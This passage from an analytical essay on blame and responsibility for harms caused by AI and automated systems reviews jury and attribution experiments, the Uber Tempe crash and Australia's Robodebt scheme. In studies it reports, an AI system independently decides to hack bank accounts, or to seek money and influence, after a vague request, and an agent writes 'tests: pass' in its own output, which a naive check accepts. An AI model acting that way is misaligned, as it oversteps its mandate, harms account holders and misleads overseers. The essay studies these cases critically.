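| Juror P033, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Whether blame moved to the author or the editor depends on what should have happened to the AI system's 15%. One possibility is that the company should take all of it, as an employer is liable for an employee. The division would then be 10%, 55% and 35%, which is what P167 entered. By this standard, P099 gave the company eight points too few, the author two too many and the editor six too many.

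Alternatively, the AI system's share could drop out while the others keep their proportions. The remaining shares add up to 85%, so dividing each by 0.85 gives 11.8% for the author, 47.1% for the company and 41.2% for the editor. P099's answers match these figures apart from rounding, so by this standard no blame moved.

This choice explains why the estimates range from 27% to 73%. If the company should absorb the AI system's share, blame moved to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI system (73%). If the other parties' shares should stay in proportion, blame moved that way in 26 of 95 records (27%). The second count excludes two records in which the AI system had received all the blame, because the other parties had no shares to keep in proportion.

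Under the first standard, a company should bear the fault for whatever its AI system does. That is a legal policy, perhaps a good one, rather than a finding about who is to blame, and Nguyen and colleagues don't commit themselves to it. The second standard is a better test of displaced blame, because it assumes only that jurors should judge the other parties' conduct as they did before. P033 clearly shifted blame by that standard, raising the author's share from 10% to 25% and lowering the company's from 40% to 30%, although nobody in the story had done anything new.

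Some of the change may come from participants changing their minds, because no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI system still included. The percentages also had to add up to 100%, so participants who thought the AI system's part in the harm was nobody's fault couldn't say so, and the experiment couldn't have detected a responsibility gap. The participants all had university degrees and answered alone, whereas real juries deliberate and include people without degrees.

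The third phase tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to help a victim get paid. Under some liability rules, a small change in fault greatly changes what the victim receives. For example, a victim who is 50% at fault may receive nothing. Jurors rarely crossed such a threshold after learning about it, doing so in only 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 when the juror hadn't learned about it. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together, they made findings on the victim's side of a threshold about four percentage points more likely.

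A few of the changes that crossed a liability threshold are suspicious, however. One juror cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49% while repeating the same reasons. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for the other defendant's share too. This juror assumed the company had led the user to think the novel would be safe, which the story didn't mention. Jurors who explained such changes left out the liability rule, much as AI models often leave out the hint that changed their answer.

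### When the agent chooses the means

Jurors in these cases had to divide a fixed total of blame. Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) instead rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame everyone or no one. In five online studies, British and American participants read about Henry, whose AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts and causes millions of dollars in losses.

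The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much Henry decided. When he told the AI system to make money by breaking into the bank, participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI system's at 47. When he asked it only to "generate money quickly" and it chose hacking by itself, his rating fell to 50 and the AI system's rose to 74. The first case resembles Ana's rule, and the second resembles her open-ended goal. Participants also rated Henry's ability to foresee the harm at 81 in the first case and 42 in the second, so their blame roughly followed the knowledge condition.

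In a third case, Henry didn't ask the AI system for anything. He told it about his political projects and his hope of raising money for a campaign, and it decided on its own to acquire money and influence. Participants still rated his blame at 49. Much of that blame seems displaced, since it is hard to see what he did wrong or how he could have known that mentioning a campaign would lead to a bank robbery.

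Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. The table compares average blame in the original and swapped versions.

| Version | Blame for the one giving the instruction | Blame for the one doing the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| AI tells human to hack | 57 | 87 |
| Human asks AI for money, and AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
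| AI asks human for money, and human decides to hack | 26 | 94 |

Participants blamed a human more than an AI system in the same role, whatever the role. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see AI systems as less autonomous, even when a story describes them as choosing for themselves.

The number of other parties also mattered. A fourth study added a developer who had either skipped security tests or ignored alarming results. This lowered ratings of Henry, especially when he had only asked for money, but hardly affected ratings of the AI system. A fifth study described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Henry only asked for money, his blame fell from 50 to 28, though the two groups came from separate studies, so other differences may have contributed. If the description did cause the drop, people's judgments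 are worryingly unreliable, since Henry's accountability can't depend on how many pieces of software someone lists. The effect resembles the problem of many hands, except that some of the contributors are software.

Carro and Lagnado say their results conflict with the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible when the AI system acted autonomously. They confuse being held responsible with being responsible. People may blame someone even when nobody meets the conditions for blame, which is what Danaher fears.

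### Do people blame machines more or less than humans?

How much people blame an AI depends partly on whom they compare it with. In one story from Carro and Lagnado's studies, an AI system chose to hack a bank after a user asked it for money. People blamed the AI more than the user, but less than they blamed a human who made the same choice.

Other researchers' results conflict even when their comparisons are similar. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Edmond Awad and colleagues, who found that people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when the two shared a car and both made mistakes. Matija Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more across the situations they tested. Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people blamed robots more than humans for failing to make the utilitarian choice in a moral dilemma. Even a single experiment can be hard to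 classify. According to Carro and Lagnado, Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision, but Nguyen and colleagues describe the blame in a Stuart and Kneer experiment as relatively similar for all three.

For someone in Ana's position, it matters more whether people would blame *her* less if she used an AI agent instead of Carl. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested this with 149 participants at a German university. Participants solved picture puzzles, then each chose whether another person's bonus would depend on the participant's own answers or a delegate's. The delegate was another participant in one group and an equally accurate algorithm in the other. The person affected could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

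After a failure, people gave an average of €0.85 to those who had relied on their own answers and €1.30 to those who had delegated to the algorithm. With human delegates, the corresponding amounts were €0.73 and €0.83, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegators can shift blame to machines but not to people. The evidence for that contrast is weak, because delegators received about 44 cents more with the algorithm and 10 cents more with a human, and the reported statistics imply that the difference between those two gains could easily be due to chance.

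The absence of an effect with human delegates doesn't really contradict Bartling and Fischbacher either. Their delegates chose to take money from others, whereas the delegates in this experiment had only got a puzzle wrong, and the affected person couldn't punish them instead of the person who delegated. Participants didn't exploit the leniency towards machines: 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a human, which isn't a significant difference.

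*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found an effect in the opposite direction. Across four studies, about 1,800 participants considered a bank employee who processed loans with either a human colleague or an AI system. The pair made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story didn't indicate which of them had caused it. Participants rated the employee's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher, out of 100, when the colleague was an AI system. The effect appeared even when participants imagined being the employee. In one study, they rated their own responsibility at 56 with an AI system and 45 with a human.

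Nyilasy and colleagues didn't register their predictions in advance, but the effect was consistent across the studies. They found evidence that it arises because people see the AI system as having less autonomy, and so assume the human had the discretion. This could reconcile their results with much of what Carro and Lagnado found. Henry's AI system explicitly chose to hack the bank, whereas the loan story left open who had decided what. When people aren't told how much an AI system decided, they may assume it did what someone wanted. But this doesn't explain the leniency Feier and colleagues reported, since their algorithm had little discretion either.

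The loan studies measured responsibility in general, so they don't show whether participants resented the employee or mainly thought that she should have caught the mistake. If they resented her more because her colleague was a machine, some of that blame was displaced, since her own conduct was the same in both versions. But they may have thought that an employee has to check an AI system's work more carefully than a competent colleague's. That expectation would be reasonable only if she had the time and authority to check the system's work.

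## Blame and explanation falling on the nearest worker

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named a position that workers like the bank employee in the loan studies can end up in. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the harm falls on the nearest human and the technology is protected.

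One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators relied on another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the filter problem that started the accident. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

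In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the autopilot has met that standard, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned, even if years of automated flying have left him out of practice.

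Operators don't always get the blame. After the Therac-25 overdoses, newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. Investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly just after a widely reported accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

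She describes the responsibility as misattributed, so by her definition the blame is displaced. But "limited control" covers a wide range of cases. If a worker couldn't have prevented or foreseen the harm, all the blame they get is displaced. If they had some control and knew the risk, they deserve part of the blame and only the excess is displaced. Delegation transfers responsibility to a worker only if it gives them the control and knowledge that responsibility requires, and operating the system doesn't guarantee either.

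Blaming a worker can also shield the people who designed her job, even when she deserves all the blame she gets, because others may stop looking once they have found one culprit.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

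The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but doesn't assign blame. The table shows the last seconds as the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs them.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards the centre console |
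| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Places an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
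| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Several of Uber's design choices contributed to this sequence. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to consider that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

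Uber suppressed braking for one second so that false alarms wouldn't make the car swerve or brake violently. The system gave the operator no warning during that second. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the system wouldn't brake that hard even to soften the impact.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two sets of radar might interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

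About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one, which let it run more cars. That left Vasquez as the main safeguard. According to the NTSB, her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

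The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising operators poorly and failing to deal with *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that hadn't put safety first.

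The criminal law dealt only with Vasquez, the driver. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that she wouldn't rule out charges against the driver. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and said the police should investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). By then Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

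Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). KTNV reported that the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

### Who was responsible in Tempe

The county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, defended the prosecution of Vasquez. In a statement quoted in Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023), she said that safety must always be a driver's first priority, whatever technology the driver has.

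There is a good case for this view. Vasquez had enough control, because she could have braked in time if she had been watching. She also had the relevant knowledge. Uber had trained her to expect jaywalkers and prohibited operators from using phones, and she had completed the route 73 times with the system driving.

Uber gave Vasquez a job that people do badly. According to the NTSB, humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and they get worse as the automation gets more reliable. That would help excuse her if her mind had wandered, but it is a weaker excuse for playing a television show. By the NTSB's timings, the show started about three minutes before the car reached a public road. If so, she arranged the distraction before boredom could have set in, and tracing makes her responsible for its effects, as it does for someone who drinks before driving.

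All three facets therefore apply to her to some extent. Looking away was her own act, and she did it often enough to suggest a habit, though one evening is weak evidence about her character. She is answerable for watching her phone instead of the road, but not for the software's failure to brake. She is accountable for taking too little care for the safety of people on the road, and her responsibility extends to Herzberg's death because she could foresee that someone might step out.

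This judgment would be different if Vasquez had been reporting an unusual event on the tablet when Herzberg stepped out. Operators had to look away from the road to make these reports, so she would have been following Uber's instructions, and blaming her for the death would have been a clear case of displaced blame.

The people who ran Uber's tests had a different kind of control. They couldn't have braked that night, but they could have kept the second operator or paused testing until the Volvo's emergency braking worked alongside their own system. They also had reason to know that their main safeguard, the operator's attention, was unreliable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, even though supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras facing the driver's seat.

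They are answerable for these decisions, and some of their reasons were good, since sudden braking after a false alarm can also cause a crash. It is harder to justify removing a layer of protection while knowing that operators sometimes ignored the road. Whoever made that choice exposed people to the risk every night, across a fleet of 40 cars in Tempe alone, and may well be more to blame than Vasquez.

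The NTSB's findings are about the company, however, and don't settle which individuals knew enough to be at fault. Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture* quotes Sumwalt as calling the failures of both the system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem". That sounds like a flaw in the company's character. List and Pettit's view of companies would allow us to attribute it to Uber itself, but Porter would attribute it only to the people inside.

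The driving system itself bears none of the three, since it had no cares, judgments or regard for anyone.

Much of the blame Vasquez received was fitting, so she wasn't a moral crumple zone in the full sense. But she was the only person prosecutors charged, which fits the pattern Elish describes. The prosecutor's decision not to charge Uber doesn't show that nobody there was morally at fault, since criminal guilt has its own requirements.

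Elish also asks whether the safety driver's job was reasonable in the first place. Porter and colleagues hold that an assigned duty must be achievable. Nobody could have acted on an alarm that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Watching the road is achievable for a while, but Uber's rules allowed up to four and a half hours of driving without a compulsory break. When testing resumed, Uber put two people in each car, required a break after two hours and installed a camera system that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on.

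### Workers who explain decisions they didn't make

Vasquez could have braked, but other workers have to face the people affected by decisions they had no power to change. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers (six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management) about the AI systems they used. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half and took place at work, where participants demonstrated the system. Lee and colleagues found that AI played three roles.

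| Role of the AI | Example | Who decides | What the worker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Software that flags possible abnormalities in medical scans | The worker | Check the output and make the decision |
| Arbiter | Software that approves or refuses loans | The AI system | Explain the decision to the customer |
| Manager | Software that allocates shifts or recommends job candidates | The AI system, by default | Comply, or justify not complying |

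When AI acts as an assistant, a worker's responsibility is much the same as it would be without AI, provided she can tell when the output is unreliable. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when a scan was of poor quality or differed from the software's training data. Without such warnings, he still makes the final decision but doesn't know enough about the advice.

Lee and colleagues call a worker in the arbiter role an *explainer-of-record*, the person through whom an institution answers for its AI system's decisions. A banker said of customers who had been refused a loan, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer had two customers in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and could only say that he didn't know why. Two branch managers thought the system had misjudged bankruptcies caused by medical bills or natural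 disasters, but they had few ways to add that context or change the result.

Lee and colleagues call this mismatch *accountability-authority asymmetry*. They use "accountability" to mean having to justify a decision or absorb its consequences, which is closer to answerability than to being a fitting target of resentment. In either sense, the demand on the banker is partly misdirected. She didn't judge the customer a bad risk, so she is like Kozlovski's messenger. Even Kiener's strict answerability requires a causal contribution to the harm, and telling someone about a refusal doesn't cause it. The managers who bought the system and withheld its reasons from staff have more to answer for, but the customer never meets them.

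The manager role affects how willing people are to disagree with the AI. A recruiting director said that his team usually followed the AI's recommendation, and that anyone who rejected it had to explain why. He had the authority to choose someone else, but agreeing was easier because it required no explanation. If a recommended candidate turned out badly, or a good one lost out, the decision would still formally be the team's.

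The study is small, and each role appeared mainly in one field, so the differences between roles might come from banking or medicine as much as from the AI's position. The interviews show that these workers felt they had to answer for the systems. Lee and colleagues interviewed no customers, patients, designers or executives, so the study can't establish whether customers blamed the workers or how their employers would have described the arrangement.

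Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes field research in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, including at a large German bank that the researchers followed from 2019 to 2025. The bank's AI system decided loan applications, and loan officers had to justify its decisions but couldn't override them. The system supplied a few bullet points of explanation, which were sometimes baffling, such as "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans.

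Many officers didn't want to admit they were confused, so they hid the AI's role and gave reasons an expert might have used, such as a weak credit history or stricter income thresholds because of inflation. These reasons didn't necessarily match the system's rules. Customers often left confused. Several noticed the officers' uncertainty, and some moved to another bank.

An officer who gives a customer a false reason for a refusal he didn't make is responsible for that falsehood. A customer who spends a year repairing a credit history that was never the problem can fairly resent him for it. The bank shares the blame if it made honesty difficult. The false reason also undermines the customer's legal position, because the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling entitles people to learn how an automated decision actually used their data.

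### Approval without understanding

Companies can avoid the loan officers' problem by requiring a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that this stops working when AI agents produce decisions faster than people can check them. They have in mind companies where agents write software, automated tests check it and a human approves each change.

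On this account, someone is responsible for a decision only if they have both authority and capacity. *Authority* is the formal right to make the decision. *Capacity* is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision is based on, what effects it will have and how it could go wrong. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the original material. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision takes effect and nobody has both authority and capacity.

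Suppose the letting platform employs Grace to approve the rejections its agent proposes. She needs four minutes to read an application and check the agent's reason, so she can review 120 in an eight-hour day. If the agent proposes 600 a day, she has 48 seconds for each. Romanchuk and Bondar think that beyond some ratio of decisions to capacity, people stop checking and approve whatever looks normal, which they call *ritual review*. An approval that took four minutes and one that took a second leave identical entries in the company's records. If Ben complains, the records will show that Grace approved his rejection.

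Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated checks makes the problem worse, because a busy reviewer will look at the green ticks instead of the original material. This is plausible for some checks. In one of their examples, a program looks for the words "tests: pass" in the agent's own output, which shows only that the agent wrote them. But a reliable check can free up time. If software confirmed that each applicant's stated income matched their payslips, Grace could spend her four minutes on the reason for refusal. Their examples are invented and they present no data, so they haven't shown which effect is more common, or that careful review collapses suddenly instead of getting gradually worse.

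"Vacuum" is also too strong a word, because even if nobody is responsible for the judgment behind Ben's rejection, a manager decided that Grace should approve 600 a day. That manager had authority over the arrangement and could have seen with simple arithmetic that it wouldn't work. Grace is also answerable for pretending to check the rejections if she approves them unread and tells nobody. But if she warned the manager, who told her to keep up, most of the blame is the manager's.

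Romanchuk and Bondar offer companies three options. A company can slow its agents to a pace that people can check, make someone responsible for whole batches of decisions or for the system, or let the system decide and treat any harm as the company's liability. The third option settles who pays but leaves Ben with nobody to question.

### Naming one accountable person

Popular advice is to name one person who is accountable for each agent. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, researcher Emma Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who will "be the one who's held responsible" if it does something wrong.

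Some evidence suggests that this makes people more careful. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that people were less likely to rely uncritically on automated advice when researchers made them accountable for their performance or accuracy. Vagueness about accountability seems to have the opposite effect. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers, who caught 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. They also assigned individuals nine percentage points less accountability for errors.

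But Wiles's advice concerns who will be *held* responsible. Naming Grace gives her a role and gives Ben someone to contact. It can't make her a fitting target of his resentment if she had 48 seconds and no way to refuse the work. For the name to track responsibility, the named person needs certain powers and resources before anything goes wrong:

- *Authority* to reverse a decision, pause the agent, and change its instructions and permissions. They must also be able to limit its workload and to overrule it without a penalty. Vasquez could brake, but she couldn't bring back the second operator.
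- *Time* to check the work they answer for, and warnings early enough to act on. For individual approvals, the number of decisions multiplied by the time each one needs must fit into the working day.
- *Information* about what the agent did and the material it relied on, as well as its known weaknesses and any complaints. They don't need to understand every calculation, because the knowledge condition requires them to foresee only the kind of harm.

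One person rarely has all of this for every decision. Grace sees the applications but can't change the pace. That is up to the platform's head of lettings, who never sees an application. It would make more sense to name the head of lettings as responsible for the arrangement, and Grace as responsible for individual decisions only if the platform cuts her workload to 120 applications a day. Neither appointment would excuse the engineers or anyone else at fault.

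The head of lettings could meet the conditions without reading everything. Suppose 5% of the agent's rejections are based on disability benefit. If she reads 30 randomly chosen rejections a day, which takes two hours, she has about a 79% chance of seeing at least one of these on the first day and about a 95% chance within two days. After that, she can't say she had no way of knowing. If she leaves the agent running unchanged, the next applicant it rejects for this reason can fairly blame her.

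Sampling works much less well for rare errors. If the agent hides one fatal warning a year for every 50,000 homes, as in the example based on Omar's death, she could read samples for years without finding one. She could fairly be held accountable for those deaths only if she knew that the agent sometimes closes messages as duplicates and had the authority to send every message about a boiler or a headache to a person instead.

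## Automated welfare decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

A letting platform can give its head of lettings the authority, time and information to answer for an AI agent. This is harder for governments, because ministers, departments, lawyers and courts each hold part of what such a person would need. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme demanded money from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients between 2015 and 2019, many of whom owed nothing. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefit, often whole years' worth. Official inquiries have since questioned the people involved at length, so we know far more about who decided what than in most cases of automated harm.

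Robodebt applied a fixed rule that officials had chosen, as Ana's agent does in the rule version. It wasn't an AI agent and had no goal to interpret. The case can show what happens to responsibility when an institution applies a bad rule to many people and nobody reviews each case, but not what happens when software works out its own criteria. The Dutch risk-scoring model comes a little closer to that, because it learned from earlier cases which applications looked suspicious, but officials still decided what to do about them.

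### How Robodebt produced a debt

Australian law based benefits on a person's fortnightly earnings, which recipients had to report. Robodebt checked these reports against annual pay figures from the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system spread a person's annual pay evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the system invited the person to show that their report was correct. If they did not, the Department of Human Services demanded repayment of the benefit it had supposedly overpaid.

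Suppose Mia has no job for the first half of the year and receives $500 a fortnight in welfare benefits (all sums for Australia are in Australian dollars). She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming them.

| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What Mia earns | $0 | $2,000 |
| What she receives in benefit | $500 | $0 |
| What Robodebt assumes she earns | $1,000 | $1,000 |

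Mia earned $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the first $100 of earnings each fortnight doesn't affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. The system assumes she earned $1,000 every fortnight, which would have reduced her benefit by $450 each time. Over 13 fortnights, it calculates a debt of $5,850, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

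Averaging is reliable for people with steady pay, which benefit recipients often don't have. Austaxpolicy cites official statistics from 2014 showing that pay varied from one pay period to the next for about 53% of casual workers. In the department's own internal analysis from 2014, just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand, according to a summary of the later public inquiry released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

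Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. Robodebt shifted this burden to the alleged debtors, and The Canberra Times describes their exhaustive efforts to gather payslips and other evidence. The scheme covered income from as far back as 2010–11, so Mia might have needed a payslip from a shop that had closed years before. She would also have had to prove that she earned nothing in the months she had no job, without any payslips to show for them.

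In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first class action settlement, put the unlawful claims at about $1.76 billion against roughly 433,000 people. The government recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). A statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims.

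### Whose policy it was

The idea came from staff at the Department of Human Services who were under pressure to find savings. A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law. In 2014 its lawyers advised that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and in January 2015 one of its officials, Andrew Whitecross, strongly advised against the proposal.

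In response, Mark Withnell, an official at Human Services, removed the references to averaging and to the need for new legislation from a draft briefing for the Social Services Minister, Scott Morrison. Social Services objected, and the version Morrison signed in February did mention the need for legislation. But the budget proposal that a Cabinet committee approved on 25 March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that the way income was assessed wouldn't change.

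Ministers gave officials the goal of saving money, and the officials chose averaging as the means. The officials then gave the software a rule. The first delegation resembles the goal version of Ana's flat, and the second resembles the rule version. Only the first left the delegates any discretion, and those delegates were human officials. Mia's debt is therefore attributable in the broad sense to the officials who designed the scheme. Ministers who didn't know about the averaging had chosen only the savings.

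That excuse no longer applied by early 2017. According to the released summary, the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel witnesses to give evidence, concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by then. The government could have dropped the scheme, but instead it attacked its critics in the media and maintained that nothing had changed. Ministers who defended the scheme at this stage became responsible for it themselves, just as Ana would become responsible for Ben's rejection if she let it stand after hearing his complaint.

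It is harder to say whether the debts reflected anyone's character. The Royal Commission described a strong drive for savings and urged politicians to stop portraying taxpayers and welfare recipients as opposing groups. Someone who thinks recipients are probably cheating will find it natural to make them prove their honesty. But others may have gone along because they feared their managers or didn't know the law, and the debt letters would have looked the same.

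### Reasons people withheld

Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough to explain briefly. Mia couldn't get an explanation because people chose not to give one, not because the technology was opaque.

In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, investigated the scheme and concluded in April that it was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled that investigation. The scheme continued for more than two years after the Ombudsman's conclusion.

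The Department of Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC to review what had gone wrong, but never received its final report. The anti-corruption commission thought it more likely than not that Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary at the department, told PwC not to deliver the report, and that the motive was fear of a leak. A presentation with much the same criticisms still went to the minister, because Cabinet secrecy was likely to keep it from the public.

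In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful, and the scheme ended that November. Officials could have explained the debts all along, but they could not have justified them, because an annual average is no evidence that Mia was working in a particular fortnight. Officials who believed in the scheme could at least have said why they trusted averaging, and Mia could have told them why they were wrong in her case.

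Most of the answers came out only at the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. It recommended that departments explain in plain language how automated decisions work, give people a clear way to seek review, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Publishing the rule would probably have exposed Robodebt within weeks. Publishing would reveal less about a system that had learned its criteria, because the department might not know what those criteria were.

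### Whom the inquiries blamed

The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which reported in March 2026. The table compares findings on five of them. The anti-corruption commission cleared the sixth, Annette Musolino, who had been the chief lawyer at Human Services.

| Person and position | Royal Commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Acted deliberately to mislead Cabinet | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services officials about averaging |
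| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly did things that were meant to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | The same finding as for Wilson | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Knew that the briefing for Morrison involved averaging | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, Social Services Minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by not making an obvious inquiry | No corrupt conduct, and not personally at fault |

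The Royal Commission also criticised Stuart Robert, a minister who defended the scheme in its last months. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* quotes the Commission's finding that Robert cited statistics "which he knew could not be right".

The two commissions disagreed most sharply about Morrison. He had signed a document that mentioned the need for new legislation, and a month later took a proposal to Cabinet that said none was needed. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why. The anti-corruption commission replied that departments often changed their views while working on a proposal, and that ministers treated the final version as a guarantee from the department heads. Morrison's portfolio had 51 proposals in that budget, and the Cabinet committee worked mainly from summaries. If he had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now understood the law better,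 and he would not have been at fault for accepting that.

The volume of work is a reasonable excuse for Morrison, as it would be for Grace with her 600 rejections a day, although it reflects badly on a process that gave ministers so little time for each decision. The argument about what officials would have replied is weaker, because to answer a direct question from the minister, somebody would have had to write down why the legal objection no longer applied, and a lawyer might then have checked that reason. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the result as clearing him of misleading Cabinet.

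The anti-corruption commission didn't say that he had nothing to answer for. Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, an elected official must answer to parliament for each government decision, whether or not they are personally at fault. This is close to Kiener's strict answerability, and it gives the public someone to question even when it isn't fitting to blame the minister.

How many people were to blame depends on how much ignorance excuses. In a judgment quoted by the anti-corruption commission, Murphy wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that proving they actually knew the scheme was unlawful is a separate question. The list of guilty people may be short on Rosen and Zimmerman's strict view of ignorance, but it is considerably longer if it is enough that people should have known. The looser standard seems right here, because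 it takes no legal training to realise that people on benefits often have irregular work. Anyone who demanded thousands of dollars from them without noticing this was giving little thought to their interests.

### What followed for the officials

Nobody faces prosecution over the two corruption findings. The anti-corruption commission decided it didn't have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because criminal courts can't use key admissions people made during its investigation. This is a trade-off between two of the facets. An inquiry can get fuller answers from officials if those answers can't be used to convict them, but the people they harmed may then learn the reasons without seeing anyone punished.

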